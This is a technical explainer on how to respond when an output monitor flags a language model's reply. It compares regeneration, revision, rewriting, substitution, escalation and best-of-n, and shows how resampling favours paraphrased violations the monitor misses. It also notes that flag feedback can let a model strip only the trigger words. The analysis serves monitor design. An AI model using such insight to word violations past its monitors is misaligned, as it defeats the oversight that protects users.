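# Regenerate, rewrite, substitute or escalate: what to do after a monitor flags a model's output

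## What a flag means and what can follow it

An output monitor is a program that checks what a language model has written, or what it is about to do, before the text reaches a user or the action takes effect. It may be a list of banned phrases, a small classifier, or a second language model that applies a written policy. Vendors usually sell monitors as "guardrails" or "content filters". A flag is the monitor's verdict that an output breaks a rule. The system then has to replace the flagged output with a new answer, a corrected version, or a stock apology, or pass the case to a person.

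Research on monitors mostly concerns how often their verdicts are right. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, points out that a company deploying a monitor also has to decide where to put it and what a flag should trigger, and that classifier accuracy alone doesn't settle either question. The response to a flag matters because if the system generates new text, the same imperfect monitor checks it, and a violation worded in a way the monitor tends to pass is more likely to reach the user than a blatant one. Any response should therefore be judged by whether it gives reworded violations further chances to get through.

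### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors give each output a score, such as a probability of harm between 0 and 1 or a severity grade, and flag it if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, grades text as Safe, Low, Medium or High for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Hu and colleagues ran it over 1,250 model responses to hand-written prompts, about half of them harmful. The service flagged 41.0% of these same responses with the threshold at Low, 9.6% at Medium and 1.8% at High.

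A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can pass a violation, which is an output that breaks the rule whatever the monitor's verdict, or it can flag a compliant output, which breaks no rule. The miss rate is the share of violations that it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant outputs that it flags. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on a related task, spotting phishing and spam, using scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The target throughout was a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. A threshold tuned in the usual way, on a validation set, missed that target and flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. Setting the threshold from the scores of 2,000 emails known to be legitimate, a method called conformal calibration, produced a stricter threshold for flagging. False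 alarms fell to 0.8%, but the miss rate doubled from 6.2% to 12.5%.

Moving the threshold often changes the false-alarm and catch rates in large jumps, because a monitor may use only a few distinct scores. Claude used only 11 in that experiment, so most possible thresholds were equivalent. GPT-4o used ten, and the same change of method, with the target still at 1%, cut its false alarms from 1.5% to 0.1% and its catch rate from 88.7% to 56.4%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a guard model that reasons in words before giving its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught only about a tenth of what it usually does. According to the same paper, production guards do run at low false-alarm rates, because operators don't want to block harmless traffic. Much of their error therefore has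 to be misses.

The probability that a flag is correct depends on the two error rates and on how common violations are. In the Microsoft benchmark, human annotators judged 46 of the 1,250 responses harmful. At the Medium threshold, the filter flagged 120 responses but missed 30 of the 46 harmful ones, a miss rate of 65%. So 16 flags were correct and 104 were false alarms, which is a false-alarm rate of 8.6% among the compliant responses. About seven in eight flags were therefore mistaken. Hu and colleagues had included a high proportion of harmful prompts in the benchmark. With the same error rates and fewer violations, an even larger proportion of flags would be mistaken.

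Monitors miss some kinds of violations more often than others. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) describes guard models as classifiers that rely mainly on surface cues, so they are effective against explicit toxicity but may struggle with harm that has no overtly toxic marker. A violation is overt if the monitor usually flags it, and paraphrased if it is worded in a way that the monitor usually passes. Both terms are relative to a particular monitor, since a language model given the policy may easily catch a sentence that a word list misses.

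### Five responses and how they differ

Engineers have many names for what a system does after a flag, and their meanings overlap heavily. The main options differ in who or what produces the replacement, what information about the flag that producer receives, and whether the monitor also checks the replacement.

| Response | Who produces the replacement | What the producer learns | Screened again? |
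|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate: draw a fresh output on the same prompt | The same model | Nothing | Yes |
| Revise: show the model its flagged output and ask for a change | The same model | That there was a flag, sometimes also why | Usually |
| Rewrite: turn the flagged output into an acceptable one | A separate model or pipeline step | The flagged text, often with the category of harm | Usually |
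| Substitute: discard the output and show something else | A person who wrote fixed text in advance, or another model | Nothing, as a rule | No need for fixed text; varies for a model's answer |
| Escalate: hold the output and pass on the decision | Nobody, unless the reviewer wants a new answer | The reviewer sees the held output | The review is itself a second screening |

It matters who or what produces the replacement, because a model that has produced a violation in response to a prompt may well produce another if given the same prompt. A person who wrote a stock sentence last month has no such tendency, but wrote it without knowing the user's question.

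Product documentation is vaguest about what the producer learns, since the word "retry" doesn't specify it. *RAIL Guard* (2026), a proposal for scoring and repairing model outputs, contrasts its method with plain block-and-retry because the model that writes the replacement is told which criteria the output failed and why. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the manual for an open-source toolkit, describes a similar action, "reask", whose prompt includes an automatically generated account of the failed criteria. Another action, "fix", edits the output programmatically. In the worked example in Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, a model has written "damn you!" and failed a toxic-language check. The fix action returns "you!", while reask sends the model an error message that lists the forbidden words.

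Even this toy example shows the difficulty. A model that knows which words drew the flag can use that information to remove the hostile content, or to remove only those words and keep the hostility.

The obvious safeguard is to screen the replacement too. Hu and colleagues' system rewrites a flagged response once and passes the result through the same filter. If the filter flags it again, the system blocks the turn. This catches a rewrite that is still overtly harmful, but it is less reliable when the rewrite expresses the same harmful content in different words, because the second check misses the same kinds of harm as the first. Hu and colleagues say the check "guarantees consistency with the deployed filter, not ground-truth safety".

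A system can respond differently to different flags. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a pipeline that produces automated research reports. Its output guard blocks prohibited content but revises text with a fixable fault, such as a privacy leak or profanity, before release. Bista and colleagues set several thresholds on one score. Depending on how rare such a score is among legitimate emails, their system clears the message, sends it to an analyst, sends it to a specialist, or automatically applies a block that staff can reverse.

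### The choice as a product setting

Many developers make this decision by choosing from a menu in a control panel. In CX Agent Studio, Google's product for building customer-facing agents, each type of guardrail has an "outcome" setting. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* lists three options for it: "Say exactly", "Handoff to an agent" and "Generate a response". Developers can set the strictness of the check separately. For categories such as harassment and dangerous content, Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for the same feature, lists thresholds that range from blocking anything with at least a low probability of harm to blocking only what has a high probability.

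"Say exactly" is substitution with fixed text. The developer supplies one or more canned replies, and the system picks one at random. "Handoff to an agent" transfers the conversation to other software rather than a person, since the reference requires the receiving agent to belong to the same application. It is closest to substitution by another model, at least for that turn. How to classify "Generate a response" depends on the prompt the agent answers from, which is either written by the developer or Google's default. The developer therefore decides how much the model learns about the flag. The option is close to revision if the prompt describes the forbidden topic, and closer to regeneration if it just asks for a polite answer, though the instructions differ from those behind the flagged draft. The reference has no field in any of the three actions for screening the replacement again.

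ElevenLabs' *Guardrails* divides the options differently. When a reply from one of the company's voice or text agents fails a check, the platform can either end the call or retry up to three times, checking each new attempt. "Retry" covers most of the options in the table above, depending on the feedback template, so any comparison with "end call" has to specify which template is used. The default template gives the model the reason for the block and an instruction to apologise in a set sentence, which amounts to substitution with the model delivering the text. Another quotes the blocked reply and requests a new answer that follows the rule, which is revision. Two more are instructions to transfer the conversation, either to another agent or to a human operator.

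AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes two options, which are to replace the content with a set message or to mask the offending part with a placeholder. AWS's general advice to developers, *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, adds disclaimers and human review to the possible fallbacks and reserves human review for the most critical responses. UiPath, which makes office-automation software, lets a guardrail on an agent's tools assign the case to a person through an escalation app. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how developers can resend a request to another Claude model after a safety classifier declines it.

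All of these options require holding the output back while the monitor checks it, which adds a delay. ElevenLabs puts this delay at 200 to 500 milliseconds. It also offers a streaming mode without the delay, but the user may then hear or read part of a reply before the check is finished. Retrying is unavailable in that mode because nobody can replace a sentence the user has already heard.

### Harmful exposure and usefulness

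Comparing responses to a flag requires measuring what the user ends up seeing, not only the monitor's verdicts. Hu and colleagues use two measures, both calculated over all turns, where a turn is one user prompt and its final result. Harmful exposure is the share of turns that end with a violation shown to the user. Usefulness is the share that end with a safe, relevant answer shown to the user.

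"Relevant" here refers to how well a response addressed the prompt, which annotators scored from 1 to 3. A generic refusal such as "I can't assist with that" scored 1 and did not count as relevant, so a fixed apology adds nothing to usefulness. A refusal that named the problem with the request and suggested a safe alternative did count, and it can add as much to usefulness as a full answer.

Either measure on its own recommends something absurd. With no filter, 94.00% of turns in the benchmark were useful, and since a filter that only blocks can never add a useful reply, no blocking arrangement could beat that figure. A company that looked at usefulness alone would switch the monitor off and accept that 3.68% of turns ended in harm. With filters on both the prompts and the responses, harmful exposure fell to 0.96%, the lowest of any arrangement in the study, and usefulness fell to 45.84%.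 A company that looked at exposure alone would choose this one and fail more than half its users. (It could do better yet by showing nobody anything.)

Exposure also favors heavy blocking in a less obvious way. A filter on prompts alone cut exposure from 3.68% to 1.28%, but it blocked 49.76% of all turns. Blocking the same number of turns at random would have cut exposure to about 1.85%. Among the replies that users did see, the harmful share fell only from 3.68% to 2.55%. Hu and colleagues prefer exposure to this conditional rate because, they argue, more blocking mechanically improves the conditional rate. That seems backwards, because blocking at random leaves the conditional rate roughly unchanged and lowers exposure in proportion to the turns blocked. Exposure is still the better measure of harm done, but it needs to be reported alongside usefulness to show what was lost in reducing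 it.

They combine the two by setting a ceiling on harmful exposure and choosing the most useful arrangement that stays under it. Whoever runs the system has to decide how high the ceiling is, which is probably unavoidable. Every violation above the chosen severity counts as one unit, so an ugly insult counts the same as workable instructions for violence.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts in answer to ordinary prompts, of which 900 are compliant, 80 are overt violations and 20 are paraphrased violations. The monitor's pass rate, the share of outputs of a given kind that it lets through, is 95% for compliant drafts, 5% for overt violations and 80% for paraphrased violations. The same model then writes another 1,000 drafts, checked by the same monitor, in answer to violation-prone prompts, which are prompts that it mostly answers with violations. Of these drafts, 100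 are compliant, 720 are overt violations and 180 are paraphrased violations.

| Prompts | Kind of draft | Drafts | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Compliant | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Ordinary | Overt violation | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Ordinary | Paraphrased violation | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Ordinary | All | 1,000 | 875 | 125 |
| Violation-prone | Compliant | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Violation-prone | Overt violation | 720 | 36 | 684 |
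| Violation-prone | Paraphrased violation | 180 | 144 | 36 |
| Violation-prone | All | 1,000 | 275 | 725 |

These figures are invented, and they assume a more accurate monitor than the filter in the Microsoft benchmark, with a miss rate of 20% instead of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 8.6%. The example also assumes that the pass rates stay the same on both kinds of prompt, which may not be true of a real monitor.

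If the system blocks every flagged draft, 20 violations per 1,000 turns reach users on ordinary prompts and 180 on violation-prone prompts, so harmful exposure is 2% and 18%. Usefulness is at most 85.5% on ordinary prompts and 9.5% on violation-prone prompts, assuming every compliant draft is also relevant. The monitor has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both settings, so testing the monitor alone would show no difference between them.

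Overt violations outnumber paraphrased ones four to one in the drafts, but the ratio is reversed among the violations that users see. Flags are also wrong more often on ordinary prompts, where 45 of the 125 (36%) are false alarms, than on violation-prone prompts, where 5 of the 725 are. A system that discards drafts flagged by mistake loses good answers.

No response to a flag can undo the violations that the monitor has already missed. Blocking therefore leaves 20 violations on ordinary prompts and 180 on violation-prone prompts. Replacing the flagged output with new text can at best match those totals, because any violation in the new text that passes the monitor adds to them. Such additions could occur in up to 125 turns on ordinary prompts and 725 on violation-prone prompts, where a fresh draft from the same model would be a violation nine times in ten.

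## Regenerating until the monitor passes a reply

Regenerating until the monitor passes a reply is known in statistics as rejection sampling. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it for language models as generating complete outputs until a verifier, the paper's term for a monitor, accepts one.

Nothing carries over between attempts, so the model's tenth draft on a prompt is as likely to be a violation as its first. Users still see a different mix of replies from the mix the model drafts, because the monitor passes some kinds of draft more often than others.

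### How selection changes the mix

Suppose a share f of the model's drafts on a given prompt are of a particular kind, such as paraphrased violations. The monitor passes a share q of that kind and a share p of all drafts. The first draft is of this kind and passes with probability f × q. The model writes a second draft only if the monitor flags the first, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the second draft adds (1 − p) × f × q. The third adds (1 − p)² × f × q, and so on. These terms sum to f × q/p, so the kind's share of shipped replies is q/p times its share of drafts.

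On the violation-prone prompts in the worked example, the monitor passes 27.5% of all drafts but 80% of paraphrased violations. Regenerating until a reply passes therefore multiplies the share of paraphrased violations by 2.9, from 18% of drafts to 52% of shipped replies. The share of overt violations falls from 72% to 13%, and the share of compliant replies rises from 10% to 35%. Regenerating ships 655 violations per 1,000 turns, compared with 180 under blocking. On ordinary prompts, the number rises only from 20 under blocking to 23.

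On ordinary prompts, the monitor passes 87.5% of all drafts, so paraphrased violations are slightly rarer among shipped replies than among drafts. On violation-prone prompts, their share nearly triples between drafts and shipped replies, because the monitor removes most of the other drafts.

This can happen even if the model isn't trying to get past the monitor. A model with no knowledge of the monitor and no memory of earlier attempts would produce the same result, because the monitor alone determines which replies get through. So an operator who finds that half the replies on some topic are smoothly worded violations can't conclude from that alone that the model is evading the monitor.

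### How far the mix can shift

If a share p of all drafts passes the monitor, regenerating can make any kind of output at most 1/p times as frequent as it was among the drafts, because no kind can pass more than 100% of the time. That limit is 1.14 on the ordinary prompts and 3.6 on the violation-prone ones. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that 1/p is also the average number of draws it takes to get a reply accepted, so an operator can estimate the largest possible distortion from the logs. If a prompt takes four draws on average, regenerating may have made violations on that prompt up to four times as frequent.

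Theorists usually state the same limit in terms of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. To compute it here, we divide each shipped reply's frequency among shipped replies by its frequency among drafts, take the logarithm, and average over the shipped replies. Since none of these ratios exceeds 1/p, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), which is 0.19 bits on the ordinary prompts and 1.86 bits on the violation-prone ones.

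*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the check always gives the same text the same verdict, regenerating until a reply passes produces a divergence from the original model of exactly log(1/p), where p is the probability that a draft passes. No other method whose outputs always pass can have a smaller divergence. Regenerating keeps the model's own proportions among passing texts and scales them all up by 1/p. Any other distribution over passing texts has a divergence of log(1/p) plus its own divergence from those proportions. Regenerating is therefore the smallest change to the model's behavior that guarantees a passing reply. This is attractive if most drafts are fine, but staying close to the model is a poor goal if nine in ten are violations.

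*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) describes an algorithm that resamples a model's output until the text is not much more probable under that model than under reference models treated as safe. Its copyright guarantee weakens by the same quantity, the logarithm of one over the acceptance probability, so it is weakest on the prompts that need the most retries.

The q/p rule assumes that the system redraws whole replies. Some systems check text as the model produces it and redraw only the latest token, a word or fragment of a word. Botta and colleagues give a small counterexample in which the valid outputs are strings of zeros and ones with at least one zero. A checker of partial strings has nothing to reject until the final digit. If every earlier digit was a one, the checker then forces a zero, and that string comes out twice as often as any other valid string.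 In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) explain that enforcing constraints token by token distorts the model's distribution, while redrawing complete outputs preserves it but wastes computation. Their method records openings that it has proved invalid and never returns to them, which saves draws without distorting the distribution.

The rule also applies to each prompt separately, so averages over mixed traffic can mislead. Suppose 95% of a service's prompts are ordinary and 5% are violation-prone, with the figures from the example. The monitor then passes 84.5% of all drafts, and blocking lets 28 violations per 1,000 turns reach users. Unlimited regeneration would let through 54, not the 33 obtained by dividing 28 by 0.845, because violation-prone prompts are redrawn disproportionately often. Those prompts would account for 60% of the violations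 that users see.

### A limit on the number of draws

Real systems stop after some number of attempts, and the simplest thing to do then is to block. Let v be the share of first drafts that are violations and pass the monitor, which is 18% on the violation-prone prompts. With at most K draws, the sum above stops after K terms, and the share of turns that end with a shipped violation is

(v/p) × (1 − (1 − p)^K).

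*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for the probability of submitting a correct answer. For K = 3 on the violation-prone prompts, the formula gives 0.655 × (1 − 0.725³), or about 405 violations per 1,000 turns. Blocking at the first flag corresponds to K = 1.

| Draws allowed | Ordinary: compliant | Ordinary: violations | Ordinary: blocked | Violation-prone: compliant | Violation-prone: violations | Violation-prone: blocked |
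|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 855 | 20 | 125 | 95 | 180 | 725 |
| 3 | 975 | 23 | 2 | 214 | 405 | 381 |
| 10 | 977 | 23 | 0 | 332 | 628 | 40 |
| No limit | 977 | 23 | 0 | 345 | 655 | 0 |

The cap on regeneration changes how many replies users get but not the composition of those replies. On violation-prone prompts, 65% of the replies shown are violations in every row, and four in five of those violations are paraphrased. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove a similar result for their own algorithm, which draws from several models, tends to accept outputs to which enough of them assign high probability, and abstains after a set number of rounds. More rounds make abstention rarer but do not change the distribution of the outputs it returns. A team that measured harm only among the replies shown would see no difference between blocking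 and unlimited regeneration, although harmful exposure is 18% with blocking and 65% with unlimited regeneration.

Kalai and colleagues also use a bound that is useful when p is unknown. Since 1 − (1 − p)^K is never more than K × p, allowing K draws multiplies the exposure under blocking by at most K. With three draws, the 180 violations could have risen to at most 540. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) gives a similar fix for the copyright algorithm. It sets the number of draws in advance and uses the safe model's output if none qualifies, so the guarantee depends on the number of draws, whatever the acceptance rate.

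Whether to draw another reply depends on what it is likely to add. On ordinary prompts, draws produce about 43 compliant replies for every violation that passes the monitor. On violation-prone prompts, they produce roughly one for every two. These ratios are the same for the first draw as for the tenth. If an operator knew that a prompt was violation-prone, and thought a shipped violation did more than half as much harm as a good answer did good, the right number of draws would be zero. If the operator knew the prompt was ordinary and computation were free, there would be no reason to cap the draws unless a violation did more than about 43 times as much harm as a good answer did good. An intermediate cap makes sense mainly because the system cannot tell which kind of prompt it has.

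### Resampling code against incomplete tests

The best-known evidence on this comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed a set of unit tests, which are short automatic checks of a program's behavior. They used two collections of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much larger test suites. The original tests could therefore serve as the imperfect monitor, and the extended tests as the measure of whether a program was actually correct. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones corresponded to a missed violation. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and most produced at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

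Even with unlimited resampling, a model's accuracy can rise only to the share of its passing programs that are correct, which is the q/p rule again. For several weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of retries would have let them catch up. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Most of this effect came from exercises whose original tests were poor, so average test quality would have been an unreliable guide to the risk on any one exercise.

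Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results with a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. They replayed the samples in 1,000 random orders and looked for the number of attempts with the highest average score, without counting the computation used. With a penalty of four points, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. In their theoretical model, with parameters measured on the same exercises, a penalty of ten points made the best number zero for almost every language model.

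Extra attempts do harm, even though each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, because exercises differ in difficulty. In the parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 58% of exercises are easy, with 87% of programs correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The tests catch three-quarters of wrong programs. By the q/p rule, unlimited resampling ends with a wrong program on about 4% of easy exercises and 63% of hard ones. The easy exercises are mostly finished after a draw or two, so later attempts go to the hard ones.

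For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose much more gradually with further attempts, and the best number of attempts was much higher than for the other models, especially with small penalties. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, but their conclusion about the ceiling does not depend on it.

### What later work on imperfect verifiers adds

The strongest model in that study, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes on exercises of this kind. The formula still applies as models improve, but the measured rates become outdated, and it matters which of them change.

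Iyengar, at Microsoft Research, looked at how often wrong programs passed the tests, which corresponds to a monitor's miss rate. On HumanEval this rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Weaker models' passing programs can still be wrong more often, because a strong model writes few wrong programs, even though those few are harder to catch. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10% (invented figures), and the tests pass every correct program. At the pass rates above, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's. Iyengar presents the result as a replication, but the HumanEval samples come from Stroebl and colleagues' own release, so it is better read as a second analysis of the same data.

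A miss rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's. Iyengar found a partial remedy for monitors that give scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 16 of 19 scoring models passed a stronger model's wrong answers more often than a weaker model's when the threshold was fixed. After he reset the threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did, which is about what chance would give. This remedy doesn't work for pass-or-fail tests, because they have no threshold to reset.

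Checking each draft several times would remove most misses if the monitor missed violations at random, but not if it kept missing the same ones. Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight language models judging the same mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change reduced acceptance by a quarter. So some wrong answers persuade most judges, and how common they are depends on the subject. A paraphrased violation is likely to pass repeated checks in much the same way.

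How closely the two models are related also matters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a verifier could improve a solver's accuracy through unlimited resampling. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. The measure predicted the actual improvement well in real retry loops of up to ten attempts, run on 144 pairings of solver and verifier. The study tested correctness, and its results may not hold for safety rules, but a company that uses one model family to both write and monitor replies has some reason to test the combination.

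In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive a retry policy from the difficulty effect. With a fixed budget and many problems, it is better to try every problem once before returning to the failures than to keep retrying one until it is solved. They prove that this also holds for imperfect verifiers whose false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than one. A chat service cannot swap a user's question for an easier one, but the argument still applies in weaker form. A flag is some evidence that the prompt is difficult, so a second draw on a flagged prompt should be less likely to succeed than a first draw on a new one.

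### Unit tests and safety monitors compared

Stroebl and colleagues say their theoretical results hold in any domain. They are right about the ceiling, because any monitor that judges each output separately and passes some violations will produce one. But the size of the problem may differ in other domains, for several reasons.

Wrong programs were common in their experiments, while violations are rare on most of the prompts a chat service receives. On the ordinary prompts in the worked example, the ceiling is already 97.7% compliant. Their experiments resemble the violation-prone prompts, so how much their pessimistic results matter to a service depends on how many such prompts it gets.

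They also assumed that their tests rejected no correct programs. Safety monitors flag many compliant replies, as the Microsoft benchmark showed. This difference favors regenerating, because a discarded draft may have been compliant, in which case the next one probably will be too. If every prompt in that benchmark had the same mix of compliant and violating drafts, regenerating on the 120 turns flagged at the Medium threshold would have produced about 117 compliant replies and three violations. The prompts actually varied widely, so there would probably be more than three violations.

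On a hard programming exercise, only a working program counts as a good outcome. On a violation-prone prompt, a refusal that suggests something safe also counts. Regenerating will find such refusals if the model's drafts include them, which depends on its training, but it cannot produce any kind of reply that the model never drafts.

Two older experiments tested redrawing directly on harmful text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) let a model try up to four times to continue a passage. They stopped when a toxicity classifier gave a very low score and otherwise kept the lowest-scoring attempt (a small version of best-of-n). They scored the results with a different classifier. The probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts. The baseline had no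 filter, so the comparison cannot show whether blocking would have done better, but redrawing clearly helped less where the model was already inclined to produce toxic text.

Their study also found that its methods for reducing toxicity, which included filtering training data as well as redrawing, made the models worse at producing text about marginalized groups, including positive text. The q/p rule explains how redrawing can do this. If a monitor passes 60% of harmless replies that mention some group, and 87.5% of drafts overall, those harmless replies become about a third rarer among the replies shipped. Users would see fewer mentions of the group, but no refusals or error messages.

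The other experiment came out much better. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect whether a character was injured in the next sentence of a story, and redrew sentences until one passed, with a limit of 100 attempts. They set the threshold so strictly that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. It missed only two or three of the 2,447 sentences that contained an injury, depending on the version. With a miss rate near 0.1%, the q/p ratio for injuries is tiny even on a gory story, so redrawing does little harm. This result applies to the kind of text the model normally wrote. People who searched for failures could still find them, and the ones that remained after further training tended to imply an injury without mentioning it. A low average miss rate is therefore weak evidence about a prompt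 on which the model mostly writes paraphrased violations like these.

### The case for regenerating

Regenerating gives the model another chance when the monitor wrongly flags an acceptable reply. In the worked example, allowing three draws instead of one on ordinary prompts raises compliant replies from 855 to 975 per 1,000 turns and adds three violations. A second attempt matters even more if the monitor is strict. Iyengar reports that when a coding agent had one try at fixing a real software fault, discarding the patches that a language-model checker rejected cut the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and there was nothing to replace them with. A lenient threshold was worth using with two attempts, and a stricter one was worth using with four or more.

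Readers rated Ziegler and colleagues' filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones. The filtered version won 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality, although the system rejected 50–60% of the sentences it drew. It therefore drew an average of two to two and a half sentences for each one it accepted. If it had blocked sentences at the same threshold instead of redrawing them, many of the stories would have had no next line.

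This suggests combining a stricter threshold with a small number of redraws. Suppose the operator in the worked example tightens the monitor until false alarms rise from 5% to 25%, and that this halves the pass rate for paraphrased violations to 40% and cuts the rate for overt ones to 1%. (Bista and colleagues measured about the same tradeoff for phishing emails, with five times the false alarms for half the misses.) The operator then allows one redraw before blocking. Compared with immediate blocking at the original threshold, compliant replies on ordinary prompts rise from 855 to 888 and violations fall from 20 to 12. On violation-prone prompts, compliant replies rise from 95 to 138 and violations fall from 180 to 146. With these figures, the combination is better on both measures for both kinds of prompt, though it adds some computation and delay. If the operator removed the limit on redraws,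 violations on the violation-prone prompts would climb to 514.

To find out whether a real monitor improves this much when tightened, the operator has to measure it at the strict setting. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at a lenient threshold, where nearly every draft passes, do not determine results at a strict one. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, verifiers that performed alike at lenient thresholds diverged widely as the threshold rose.

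The remaining advantage of regenerating is that the model gets no information about the flag, so its chance of producing a paraphrased violation doesn't change. An operator who has measured pass rates on a type of prompt can therefore calculate the effect of three redraws before enabling them. The calculation fails if the model sees its flagged draft, because the next draft then comes from a different distribution.

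## Selecting for a low monitor score: best-of-n and training on passed outputs

Regenerating accepts the first draft that scores below the monitor's threshold, however narrowly. An operator could instead use a form of best-of-n, drawing n drafts for every prompt and keeping the one with the lowest harm score. A draft that scores 0.01 is probably safer than one that scores 0.49, but best-of-n can favor low scores much more strongly than regenerating does. If a few violations have the lowest scores of all, best-of-n will keep one whenever it appears among the drafts.

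### How far best-of-n can shift the mix

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as frequent as it was among the model's drafts. This is because an output must be drawn to be selected, and n draws are at most n times as likely as one draw to include it. For regenerating, the limit is one divided by the share of drafts that pass.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Many earlier papers had treated this bound as the exact value. The table uses natural logarithms, so its figures for regenerating are the previous section's 0.19 and 1.86 bits converted to nats.

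| Method | Largest increase in any output's frequency | KL divergence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regenerate, ordinary prompts | 1.14 times | 0.13 |
| Regenerate, violation-prone prompts | 3.6 times | 1.29 |
| Best-of-4, any prompt | 4 times | at most 0.64 |
| Best-of-16, any prompt | 16 times | at most 1.84 |

Best-of-n can select equally strongly for a low monitor score on every prompt, including those where the first draft was fine, whereas regenerating selects strongly only on prompts where the monitor flags most drafts.

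On violation-prone prompts, best-of-4 has about half the divergence of regenerating, but a slightly higher limit on how much more frequent it can make any single output. The divergence is an average, so it doesn't show how each method's effect varies across outputs. Regenerating makes every passing output 3.6 times as frequent. Best-of-4 comes close to its limit only for the lowest-scoring outputs, and it makes mid-ranked outputs about half as frequent as before. Suppose 2% of the drafts on a violation-prone prompt are violations that score lower than everything else. Regenerating until an output passes would ship one of them 7% of the time, compared with 8% for best-of-4 and 28% for best-of-16.

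All this assumes that the monitor gives every draft a different score. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has only two equally likely outputs. Once best-of-n nearly always picks the better one, more draws change almost nothing, and the divergence never exceeds log 2. A monitor that only passes or flags has a similar effect. If the system picks at random among the drafts that pass, and blocks when none do, best-of-n gives the same results as regenerating with a cap of n draws. Most real monitors use more than two scores but still give some drafts the same score, like the Claude-based one that used only 11 distinct scores.

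### Why errors gather at the extreme

Most research on this problem concerns reward models, which score answers by how much a person would probably like them. Selecting for a high reward is like selecting for a low harm score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction. The winning bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, because overestimating leads to higher bids. Similarly, the best-scoring of sixteen drafts is likely to be one that the scorer has overrated.

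Most of this work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which distinguishes several ways selection can go wrong. Two matter most here. In the milder one, the score is true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality on average. With equal variances, that is half a point. The best of 16 drafts would then score about 2.5 points above the mean, where a point is one standard deviation of quality, and half of that lead would be noise. The noise makes selection less effective but not harmful, since quality still rises with every extra draft.

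Quality falls only if the errors get worse toward the extreme. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favor long answers because the longer answers in its training data were better. Selection then finds answers far longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. A safety monitor that has learned to treat mild vocabulary as a sign of a harmless reply could fail in the same way. It will be right about most drafts, but when a prompt tends to produce violations, the mildest-sounding of sixteen drafts may be a politely worded violation.

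*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some cases best-of-n falls short of the best achievable reward by at least a constant times √n × ε, where n is the number of drafts and ε is the reward model's typical error. In those cases, quadrupling the number of drafts doubles this minimum shortfall.

### Where true quality turns down

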